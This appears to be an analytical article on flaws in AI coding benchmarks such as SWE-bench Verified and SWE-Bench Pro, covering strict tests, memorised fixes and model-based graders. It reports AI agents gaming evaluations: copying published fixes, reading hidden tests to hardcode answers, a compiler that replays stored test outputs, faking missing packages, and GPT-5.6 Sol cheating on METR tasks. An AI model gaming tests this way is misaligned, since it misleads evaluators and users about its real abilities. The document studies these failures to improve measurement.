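Human screening also misses some of these faults. When OpenAI screened tasks for Verified, three developers rated each one from 0 to 3 on the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests. OpenAI excluded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either. By that rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. These shares are probably too high, because one strict developer could flag a sound task. Yet pylint-4551 passed the screening, so all three developers must have rated its tests 0 or 1.

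### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks faulty.

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
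|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests of unstated requirements | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because models failed them, not to the whole benchmark. Good models often fail tasks whose tests reject correct patches, so choosing tasks by failure gathers the faulty ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same objection, noting that such a sample shows how grading goes wrong but that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample. The audit establishes that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty.

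The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests accept at least one fix, but they may reject other correct ones. However, OpenAI doesn't explain what was wrong with the seven tasks under "Other", so 75 tasks (15%) is a safer minimum for the number whose tests reject correct patches.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro should have had fewer of these problems, because Scale AI had experts write out the requirements for each task. But Pro's tasks involve larger changes, so developers make more decisions that someone has to write down.

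For its July 2026 audit, OpenAI first ran an automatic filter over the 731 public tasks. The filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. These tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents could inspect the repository, run tests and study the failed attempts, and then a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis.

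| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Main fault: weak tests | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
| Broken for other reasons | about 170 (23%) | about 180 (25%) |

OpenAI summarises the two totals as about 30%. That figure includes tasks with weak tests, which raise scores, while strict tests lower them. Weak tests were also the largest source of disagreement between the two reviews. The last row of the table excludes tasks with weak tests, assuming one main fault per task, and this removes most of the difference. In both reviews, roughly a quarter of tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading statements. Any such tasks that the filter missed would add to this share.

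An auditor who checked the whole benchmark estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. The estimate comes from a forum comment, which is thin evidence, but it overlaps with the table's last row and the auditor is independent of OpenAI.

Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured the problem by patch instead of by task. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 Pro tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge which patches were correct. Pro's tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault with Pro, and the result depends on the accuracy of the language model's judgements. But the random sample avoids the bias of choosing tasks that models had failed.

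### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI sells coding models, and its models look better if the benchmark is to blame for their failures. The design of the February audit also favoured that conclusion, because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed. This selection covered tasks where tests might be lowering scores but left out most of those where weak tests might be raising them. For the audit of Pro, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published the overall finding but no labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check which tasks it counted.

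However, OpenAI helped create Verified and had recommended Pro, so in both audits it was also admitting its own mistakes. OpenAI also said in its February announcement that models, including its own, had memorised some solutions, which makes their scores less impressive. Anyone can confirm the faults in pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 by reading the public pull requests.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) provide a more systematic outside check and have released their data. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked each model whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. They validated this method on 206 tasks with known labels. It flagged 100 of the 112 tasks whose tests human reviewers had found too strict, and four of the 94 that appeared to be fine.

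The models then flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks (23%) and 258 of Pro's 731 public tasks (35%). These shares are higher than OpenAI's count for Verified and the adjusted figures for Pro, partly because the standard is stricter. The models were told to flag a task if they could describe a reasonable fix that would fail the tests, even if most developers would make the choice the tests require. The result for Pro is also less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be fine, so they couldn't measure false alarms there.

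### Regrading patches with looser tests

A test that could reject a correct patch may never have actually rejected one, so Aggarwal and Hu collected patches that the 30 best systems on the Verified leaderboard had submitted for the flagged tasks. They kept the 2,186 patches, across 108 tasks, that had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no pass-to-pass test.

For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests without seeing any of the patches, removing only requirements that the description did not specify. At least one fail-to-pass test still had to fail on the old code, and the reference patch and the patches that had originally passed had to pass the new tests. The model produced usable tests for 93 tasks and left the tests for the other 15 unchanged, on the grounds that they matched the description. With the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

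Some of these patches may be wrong, because a looser test can also let incorrect patches through. To estimate how often this happens, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 failed patches for these tasks, 120 (29%) then passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120. The researchers read a few patches from each of the five. In four of the tasks, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

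Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the 61% as an upper limit. The difference between 61% and 29% suggests that strict tests did reject many correct patches, although its margin of error is wide (14 to 50 percentage points). Another weakness is that Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged the tasks and rewrote the tests, so it could have made the same misjudgement twice. When the researchers withheld the judges' comments and let the model decide whether to change anything, it changed none of the 79 unflagged tasks, but this result may partly reflect its earlier verdicts.

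One of the rewritten tests, for a pylint task, became too lenient. It accepts any absolute file path that contains the name pylint. A correct patch passes, but so would one that returns `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue justifies.

Overly strict tests can be repaired more carefully. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less widely used programming languages, includes a task in which a program should accept a description in a text format called a binary. The original tests also required the program to convert descriptions from another format, the charlist, which the task statement did not require. The revised tests dropped that requirement but still checked that the program preserved a binary description exactly. Three patches by Claude Opus that had failed the original tests passed the revised ones.

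Repairing a whole benchmark takes much more work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), AI agents flagged 200 of Pro's 731 tasks in two audits, and 23 engineers reviewed every flag. The new version keeps 642 tasks, 391 of them repaired, and discards 89. Some repairs fixed weak tests or faulty environments, so 391 is not a count of overly strict tests.

### Can a programmer infer the missing details?

One reply to these findings is that programmers never work from the issue alone. They read nearby code, copy its conventions and usually write code close to what the maintainers would have written. It might therefore be fair to test for a requirement missing from the issue if the repository makes it clear. For instance, an exact error message is easier to guess if ten similar functions use the same wording.

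This is true of some tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges could not see the repository, so they may have flagged details that the existing code settles. They flagged four tasks labeled "fine", whose tests required details such as a particular list order or an exact error message. Nearly all the leading systems passed these tests, so they made the same choices as the developers.

But nearby code can also suggest a fix that the tests reject. In django-16667, a form field with separate menus for year, month and day crashed if someone submitted an extremely large number. The issue reports the crash but doesn't specify what the field should return instead. For other invalid dates, the field already returned the submitted values, so a programmer would naturally do the same. The hidden test accepts only the text `0-0-0`, so that fix fails.

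In other cases, a programmer can't infer the requirement from any convention. Existing code may suggest a naming style, but not that the solution needs a separate function called `get_annotation`, or that a request about a missing zero should include composite numbers. In django-13794, the issue is about a template filter that should join a string to a lazy string, whose value Django works out only when needed. One hidden test adds two lazy integers without using the filter, so a correct repair inside the filter fails the test.

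Two other results suggest that many of the faults remain even when the repository's conventions are taken into account. OpenAI gave its agents access to the Pro repositories so that they could separate ordinary ambiguity from missing requirements, and the review still found 200 broken tasks. On Verified, the 30 leading systems, which can also read the repository, solved on average 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had flagged and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks are harder on the whole, but the difference remained above 50 percentage points among tasks of similar difficulty.

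### METR's one issue in 27

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found far fewer wrong rejections. As part of a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches, it had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). Epoch AI, a research organisation, has also described Verified's error rate as relatively low.

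This figure need not contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because the two measure different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a task was faulty, for instance because its tests would reject correct solutions, while METR's maintainers reviewed particular patches. A strict test wrongly rejects a patch only if the patch is correct. The models in METR's study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so many of their patches may have failed because they were wrong.

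METR also defined a valid patch more strictly, as one a maintainer would merge. A patch that behaved correctly but had untidy code could therefore count as a justified failure. In METR's main study, covered in a later section, maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests.

An invented example shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose that nine of the 27 issues had tests that reject some correct fixes, and that METR reviewed one patch for each issue. If half of those nine patches were correct but failed the strict tests, and maintainers would merge half of the patches that failed this way, METR should expect to find about two wrong rejections. It would still find one or none about 30% of the time. A result of one in 27 is therefore compatible with a third of the issues having overly strict tests.

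METR took the 31 patches from a pilot and a later check rather than selecting them at random. Even a random sample of 27 would give a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 19%. The patches also came from only three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), but this probably matters less. Aggarwal and Hu flagged between 20% and 31% of tasks in each of the seven projects with at least 20 Verified tasks, so strict tests do not seem to be limited to a few projects.

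METR's figure is still useful for checking an assumption in the main study, which counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. Correcting for the observed rate of wrong rejections changed the study's results little. However, METR had so few patches that it could estimate only a single rate for all five models, and a newer model that writes more correct patches would give strict tests more opportunities to reject one.

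## Passes that do not come from solving the task

A system that passes an overly strict test has either guessed the developers' choice or known about it beforehand. Prior knowledge is one of three ways to pass without the skill that a benchmark should measure:

- The model remembers the published fix, or facts about it, from its training data. Researchers call this contamination.
- The agent finds the published fix while it is working on the task.
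- The system writes code that suits the tests but doesn't do what the task requires.

A remembered or copied patch can be correct, but its passing the tests is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new bug. Code fitted to the tests is wrong. For example, a patch could make the shop charge 90 euros whenever someone enters SAVE10 with 100 euros in the cart, but a customer with 50 euros in the cart could still use the code twice.

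### Remembered fixes

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its researchers had considered almost impossible. One was django-14725. Django can generate web forms for editing several database records at once, and the issue was a request for a way to stop these forms from creating new records. The hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did introduce this parameter, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew about it from Django's release notes.

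Strict tests therefore favour models that have memorised the original project's solution, because they reject working solutions that differ from Django's. OpenAI quotes the model's reasoning for only this task, so some of the other 30 passes could have been lucky guesses.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models on every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the issue, the reference patch and the tests, and could use up to 15 turns to try to get task details from the other model. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the answer contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

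All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the reference patch, including the line numbers. The other two published examples are weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a condition from Astropy, but the reference patch deleted those lines. GPT-5.2 reproduced a condition that the developers had added to Django's login code, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI describes this answer as the exact reference patch, but the model put the condition a few lines too early, before Django checks whether the username was passed under another name. With the condition there, users could no longer log in to a site whose code passes their email addresses under the name `email`.

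OpenAI published examples but no overall rate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated one by showing models each task's ID and a small part of the issue, then revealing more of the issue round by round. Human experts judged whether the answers contained details not yet revealed to the model. For every model, they found signs of leakage in more than 65% of Verified's tasks, and details of the patch or tests in more than 18%.

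The 65% includes answers that only named the right file or function, which a model can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% on repositories outside the benchmark. The 18% is a better guide to how many fixes the models remember.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether familiarity with the repositories raises scores. They disguised the repositories, without changing what the programs do, by rewording the issues, replacing names throughout the code (`QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`), reordering functions and rewriting the code near the bug. After reordering or rewriting code, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

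Four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points on the disguised tasks. Of the four changes, renaming lowered scores the most. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguise did not lower scores, although the agents needed more steps. The disguise alone therefore doesn't seem to make tasks much harder. However, the experiment can't separate remembered fixes from general knowledge of a project, which is a real skill. A programmer who knows Django well would also struggle if someone renamed everything in it.

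Comparing a patch's text with the reference patch also can't establish whether a model remembered the fix. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and test-writing tasks, passing patches differed too much from the reference patches for word-for-word copying to explain them. But a model can remember the main idea of a fix and write its own code, as GPT-5.2 may have done with `edit_only`. A one-line fix may also match the reference patch because it is the obvious solution.

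### Fixes found during the task

Agents with access to the web or to a repository's later history can look up a fix instead of remembering it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and a coding model called Composer. An auditing agent read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its Max setting, without seeing which had passed.

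In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project history that came with the task. Of the successful attempts, 63% relied on a retrieved fix.

Cursor then repeated the tests under restrictions. It removed the project history until grading and blocked network access, except to a list of package registries from which agents could install software. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

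| Benchmark | Model | Usual conditions | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (Max) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (Max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (Max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

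The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 under the usual conditions but lower under the restrictions, so open access affected the ranking as well as the scores.

Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved many of the tasks behind the 63% figure without looking up the fix, although it may have remembered some of the answers. If the audited attempts are the ones that produced the 87.1% score, about 55 points of that score came from attempts that retrieved the fix. Without access to the fixes, the score fell by only 14 points.

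*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports similar figures. A frontier model copied reference fixes from GitHub in 351 solved tasks, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) when GitHub was blocked. Random variation between attempts probably explains few of the losses. When SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repaired version, blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. If chance were the main cause, the two numbers should be about equal.

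Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it promotes its private benchmark as an alternative. But its own model had the largest drop on Pro, and CAIS found the same behaviour in its runs. A bigger problem is that the figures depend on the model and the prompt. Agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. In the runs for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts with the network open.

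In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how instructions affect the use of shortcuts. They ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual after removing the later history from the repositories. The same three models then checked the logs, as a panel of judges, for shortcuts such as looking up the fix, searching for leftover copies of it and writing out remembered code. The agents attempted at least one shortcut in 59% to 91% of runs. Adding an instruction to work out the solution independently reduced this to between 9% and 14%.

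Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved 89.6% of the tasks with the usual prompt and network access. Cutting off the network lowered its score to 76.9%, and so did adding that instruction with the network left on. Many agents may therefore look up fixes simply because nobody has told them not to. The panel's verdicts are less certain when an agent recalls a fix from memory, because the panel can recognise this only if the agent's reasoning or actions reveal it. Overall, human reviewers agreed with the panel about 88% of the time on whether an agent had attempted a shortcut and 82% of the time on whether it had succeeded.

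Ludwig and colleagues also used DeepSWE, whose makers wrote original tasks instead of taking them from past pull requests. With the usual prompt, the agents tried shortcuts about as often, but no more than 7.7% of runs both used a shortcut successfully and passed. So original tasks remove most of the benefit of searching, at least until someone publishes the solutions.

Leaked fixes can also mislead developers during training. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. Staff suspected a shortcut and traced the jump to a leak in the task environment. The model was being trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so such a leak can teach it to search for answers.

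### When looking up a fix is good engineering

A programmer who runs into a bug in a library should check whether its maintainers have already fixed it. If they have, installing the new version or copying the fix, where the licence allows it, is quicker and often safer than writing a new one. An agent that does this for a user has done its job well. An agent might reasonably do the same on a benchmark that doesn't forbid it.

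In a benchmark, the fix comes from later in the project's history, so the programmer who first dealt with the issue couldn't have read it. The agent must not have access to that fix if its score should predict how it will handle new bugs, but it should have web access if the purpose is to measure how well it maintains software with every resource available. Jain makes a similar distinction and asks evaluators to explain their setup when they report results.

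Reading the history from before the issue can be legitimate, because developers often use it to find out why a line of code is there. Ludwig and colleagues allow agents to read it, and the setup described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* removes only the history after the date of the issue. Cursor's restrictions remove all history, along with online documentation, so some of the drop in Cursor's scores may come from the loss of legitimate help.

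Looking up the hidden tests is harder to defend. One agent in Cursor's study found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests and the reference patch. Another obtained the test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code. Programmers read a project's tests, but they don't normally have an answer key for the change they are about to make.

### Code fitted to the tests

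An agent can most easily fit its code to tests it can see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 tasks in which agents build whole programs from a written specification. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a program that reads JSON data to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

Each task has two sets of tests. The visible tests each check one feature, and the agent can run them as often as it likes while it works. The held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as *v* − *h*, where *v* is the share of visible tests that a program passes and *h* is the share of held-out tests it passes. They argue that a program that follows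 the specification should pass both sets, because the held-out tests add no new requirements.

The most extreme case was a C compiler written by OpenAI's agent Codex. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their output in a table. Its own 2,900-line compiler only recognised each test program and returned the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

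Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure that managed the run selected versions by their visible score, so it rejected this compiler in favour of one that couldn't compile any new program.

Zhao and colleagues rarely found such deliberate exploits. More often, a program handled each feature separately but failed when a user combined them. In one case, the agent hadn't tried to get around the task but had written an incomplete database. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

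"Reward hacking gap" is therefore a misleading name for the measure, because a gap means that the visible tests overstate how well the program works, whatever the reason. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed under human supervision against a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The held-out score was lower mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. Nobody had developed the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, so fitting to those tests can't explain the gap.

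Adding visible tests had mixed results. When the researchers included tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database task but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could already write the missing code, but not one that finds combining features too difficult.

SWE-bench's hidden tests are already held out, so an agent can't store the expected answers unless it finds them. But this protection weakens if developers repeatedly use the tests to choose between versions of a system, because they are then selecting for success on those particular tests, much as the search procedure did with the C compiler.

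Hiding the tests also doesn't help if an agent can change the environment in which they run. The original SWE-Bench Pro grader used the same environment as the agent. During work on V2, some agents that couldn't download a missing software package made an imitation of it outside their patch, and the tests passed. These patches failed when the new grader applied them to a clean copy of the project. An imitation inside the patch would be copied along with it, so V2's maintainers also inspect patches for signs of one.

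### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

When evaluators detect a pass that breaks the rules, they must still decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this choice in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

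METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol got information about the hidden tests or found hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
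|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule. Counting the cheating attempts as successes would put Sol's estimate far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

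Each rule depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could. Excluding the attempts assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

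The same choice would have a large effect on Cursor's audit. Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro is 87% if retrieved fixes count as successes, about 32% if they count as failures, and about 71% if Cursor leaves those attempts out. When Cursor reran the tasks with the fixes out of reach, the model scored 73%. The closeness to 71% may be a coincidence, but with the rerun Cursor didn't have to guess what the model would have done without the published fixes.

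## Models and browser agents as graders

Cursor used a model to read agents' logs and find copied fixes. A model can also grade the fix itself, either instead of predetermined tests or alongside them. Such a judge can work in several ways, and the shop's discount code shows how they differ.

In the simplest design, the model reads the issue and the patch, then gives a verdict. It can accept patch B, which stores the codes in a set, even though an overly strict test would reject it for lacking the function `has_code`. But the model has to predict what the code will do when it runs. If the shop saved carts in a format that can't hold a set, patch B would crash the server, and a model that only reads the patch could easily miss this.

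In another design, the model works in a copy of the project, where it runs the software and the existing tests, writes new tests and reads the logs. It then gives a verdict on each written criterion, such as "entering a code twice leaves the price at 90 euros". This helps when the existing tests are weak, because the model can try inputs the developers never tested, and when a grading script crashes for reasons unrelated to the patch. However, the model has to interpret what it finds, and it may dismiss a real failure as a problem with the test setup.

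A browser agent uses the finished program as a customer would. It receives an instruction and an expected result in words, looks at a screenshot, clicks or types, and looks again. Unlike a scripted browser test, it can handle a renamed button or a different price format. But it may click the wrong thing, misread the page or take different steps each time. It could also pass patch C if it finds the button disabled after one click and doesn't reload the page.

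### Reading without running

*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a judge's verdicts change when it has no reference patch. The benchmark has 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. In some runs an agent only has to repair the code, while in full-cycle runs it must also install the software and write tests.

SWE-Judge is Claude Opus 4.5 working in the same container as the agent. It infers the requirements from the issue and the reference patch, then gives the fix up to two points for the code as written and up to two for how the code behaves when it runs.

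When the judge had no reference patch, the average score for code in full-cycle runs rose from 64.3% to 82.7%. In runs where the agent only repaired the code, it rose by 4.4 points. Nearly all of the increase came from the points for reading the code rather than the points for running it. Partly correct patches gained the most, so the judge seems to overlook missing parts of a fix without a reference.

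Another possible explanation is that the reference patch makes the judge too strict towards other designs. To test this, Guan and colleagues measured how often the judge failed a repair that the fixed tests had passed. The rate was 0.3% with the reference patch and 0.2% without it. This is reassuring only for patches that the tests accept, because it doesn't show how the judge treats a valid patch that the tests reject, the main case where a judge could be useful.

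### Disputes between scripts and a judge

Guan and colleagues found 3,267 cases in which SWE-Judge disagreed with the benchmark's grading scripts. They attribute 36.0% to scripts that were too strict and 27.0% to scripts that were too lenient. In another 32.8%, the grading process failed, for instance because a script couldn't read the format of a test log.

One of the lenient cases is django-13590. Django mishandled named tuples, which are fixed lists whose values have names. An agent's patch fixed this but broke ordinary lists and tuples, so the test for the reported fault passed while five pass-to-pass tests failed. The script checked only the test for the reported fault and gave the patch full marks. SWE-Judge ran all the tests and gave it a quarter of the marks. But SWE-bench's grading rule would also have rejected the patch because of the five failures.

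A case from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, is a better argument for using a judge. The agent had to write a test that would fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Its test file imported a function that exists only in the repaired code, so it crashed at the import on the old code. The grading script recorded a failure followed by a pass and gave full marks. SWE-Judge used the error message to determine that the test had never reached the bug.

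The examples of excessive strictness are less convincing. In Teleport, a system for controlling access to servers, a patch passed all 13 fail-to-pass tests, but the script gave it zero because the agent had changed different files from the developers. The problem there was a bad rule in the script, not overly strict tests. Another patch, for the spreadsheet library PhpSpreadsheet, was incomplete. The script gave it zero and SWE-Judge gave it a quarter of the marks, but a pass/fail grader should fail an incomplete repair. The 36.0% figure therefore does not estimate how often tests reject correct patches.

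Human reviewers examined 371 of the disputes and sided with SWE-Judge in 98.6% of them, and in 94.6% of the 93 disputes about repairs. But the reviewers saw the judge's score and reasoning before deciding, which may have swayed them. They also checked all 489 tasks in one set of full-cycle results, and 99.1% of their individual marks matched the judge's.

### Criteria instead of expected values

Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, use a judge because no single set of tests would suit their tasks. The benchmark, from the data company Surge AI, has 60 deliberately vague requests such as "Make this faster". A good answer may be a patch, a review or a warning that the request would cause harm. Experienced engineers wrote a hidden list of criteria for each task, with a median of 22 criteria per list.

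Heiner and colleagues give an invented criterion as an example, to avoid revealing real ones. A user wants a server to confirm receipt of messages even when it fails to process them, so that its partners stop resending them. The answer must either ensure that no failed message is lost or warn the user that some may be. Under the accompanying note, the judge should accept any design that keeps the messages, whereas a fixed test would need their location specified in advance. But an engineer could also write a criterion that demands a function named `has_code`, and a judge that followed it would make the same mistake as a strict test.

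The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, reads the agent's log and final report and can inspect and run the code. In 44 of the tasks, it also receives the output of fixed checks, usually the project's own tests. The judge can use this output as evidence, but the output never determines the score directly. An attempt passes only if the judge finds that it meets every criterion in the two highest levels of importance.

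For example, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and 267 tests and four browser tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and the criteria reward an agent for pointing that out. The passing tests show that the new code works but don't show whether it was needed.

A judge that reads an agent's output can also be influenced by text written to sway its verdict. Heiner and colleagues tag test output so that the judge won't mistake it for grading instructions, and they add the grading criteria to the container only after the agent has finished. Fixed tests aren't open to this kind of persuasion, though agents can still tamper with them.

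To test how well models judge such criteria, Heiner and colleagues compared three candidate judges with a software engineer on 293 verdicts from five tasks. The models agreed with the engineer on 85% to 86% of the verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. These figures may all be too high, because both engineers saw the models' verdict whenever all three models agreed. GPT-6 Sol was not one of the three, but Heiner and colleagues say it did about as well as other leading models in an internal comparison.

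If two engineers agree on only 85% of verdicts, the 99.1% match between SWE-Cycle's judge and its human reviewers looks suspiciously high. The two studies used different tasks and scales, but SWE-Cycle's reviewers may often have confirmed the judge's marks instead of forming their own opinion.

Agreement on single criteria also doesn't guarantee agreement about whole attempts. When asked which of two attempts was better, the second engineer agreed with the first on 14 of 15 pairs, and the three models agreed on 14, 13 and 9. GPT-6 Astra, which agreed on 9, had done as well as the others on single criteria, although 15 pairs are too few to say much about any one model.

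### A browser agent checked against people

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed check of a browser agent. In this benchmark, coding agents build 32 web applications, each through ten successive requests. After every follow-up request, a browser agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs five tests: three functional tests of the new feature, an integration test that usually checks whether it works with an earlier feature, and a backward test that repeats a test from an earlier request.

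One application displays a person's favourite links, and the user asks for buttons to reorder them and a way to pin some to the top. A functional test checks that an unpinned link returns to its old position. The integration test moves a link and checks that the preview page shows the new order. The browser agent answers yes, partial or no, scored as 1, 0.5 or 0.

The tests don't depend on the structure of the page, so the coding agent can design the buttons in any way. But the browser agent only clicks and types, so Nukrai and colleagues excluded tests that involve dragging, hovering, sliders or keyboard navigation. Faults in these features could go unnoticed.

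Engineers then graded 300 test runs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| Test type | Runs | Exact agreement | Kappa | Judge's average minus humans' (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 100 | 87.0% | 0.69 | −0.005 (−0.055 to +0.045) |
| Integration | 100 | 88.0% | 0.74 | +0.050 (+0.009 to +0.091) |
| Backward | 100 | 88.0% | 0.71 | +0.025 (−0.027 to +0.077) |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning complete agreement. The correction matters because most tests pass, so chance alone would produce about 58% agreement on the functional tests.

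The judge was too lenient on the integration tests, giving an average score of 0.770 compared with 0.720 from the humans. Nukrai and colleagues report that coding agents do worst on these tests, and the leniency doesn't undermine that result because stricter grading would lower the scores further. On the functional and backward tests, the difference between the judge and the humans could be due to chance.

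The humans failed 62 of the 300 runs, and the judge gave full marks to seven of these (11%) and half marks to another seven. The humans gave full marks to 212 runs, and the judge failed four of these (2%). The judge was therefore more likely to give full marks to a run the humans had failed than to fail one they had given full marks.

For 261 runs, the humans relied on the browser agent's screenshots and recorded actions, and they agreed with the judge on 95.0%. For the other 39, this evidence was insufficient, so they opened the application themselves, and they agreed with the judge on only 38.5%. These were the ambiguous cases, so the 38.5% isn't typical. But the 95.0% mainly shows that the judge interpreted the screenshots correctly. If the browser agent had never reloaded the page after patch C disabled the button, a human looking at the same screenshots might also have missed the fault.

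### Evidence from the running program

*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets rules for the evidence a judge must provide for each verdict. In its 100 tasks, which are based on interviews with staff at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, agents build the part of an application that users see. The judge, GPT-5.5, can operate the application through Playwright, and must support verdicts about behaviour with evidence from running it. Source code is enough only for criteria that the benchmark's makers have marked in advance.

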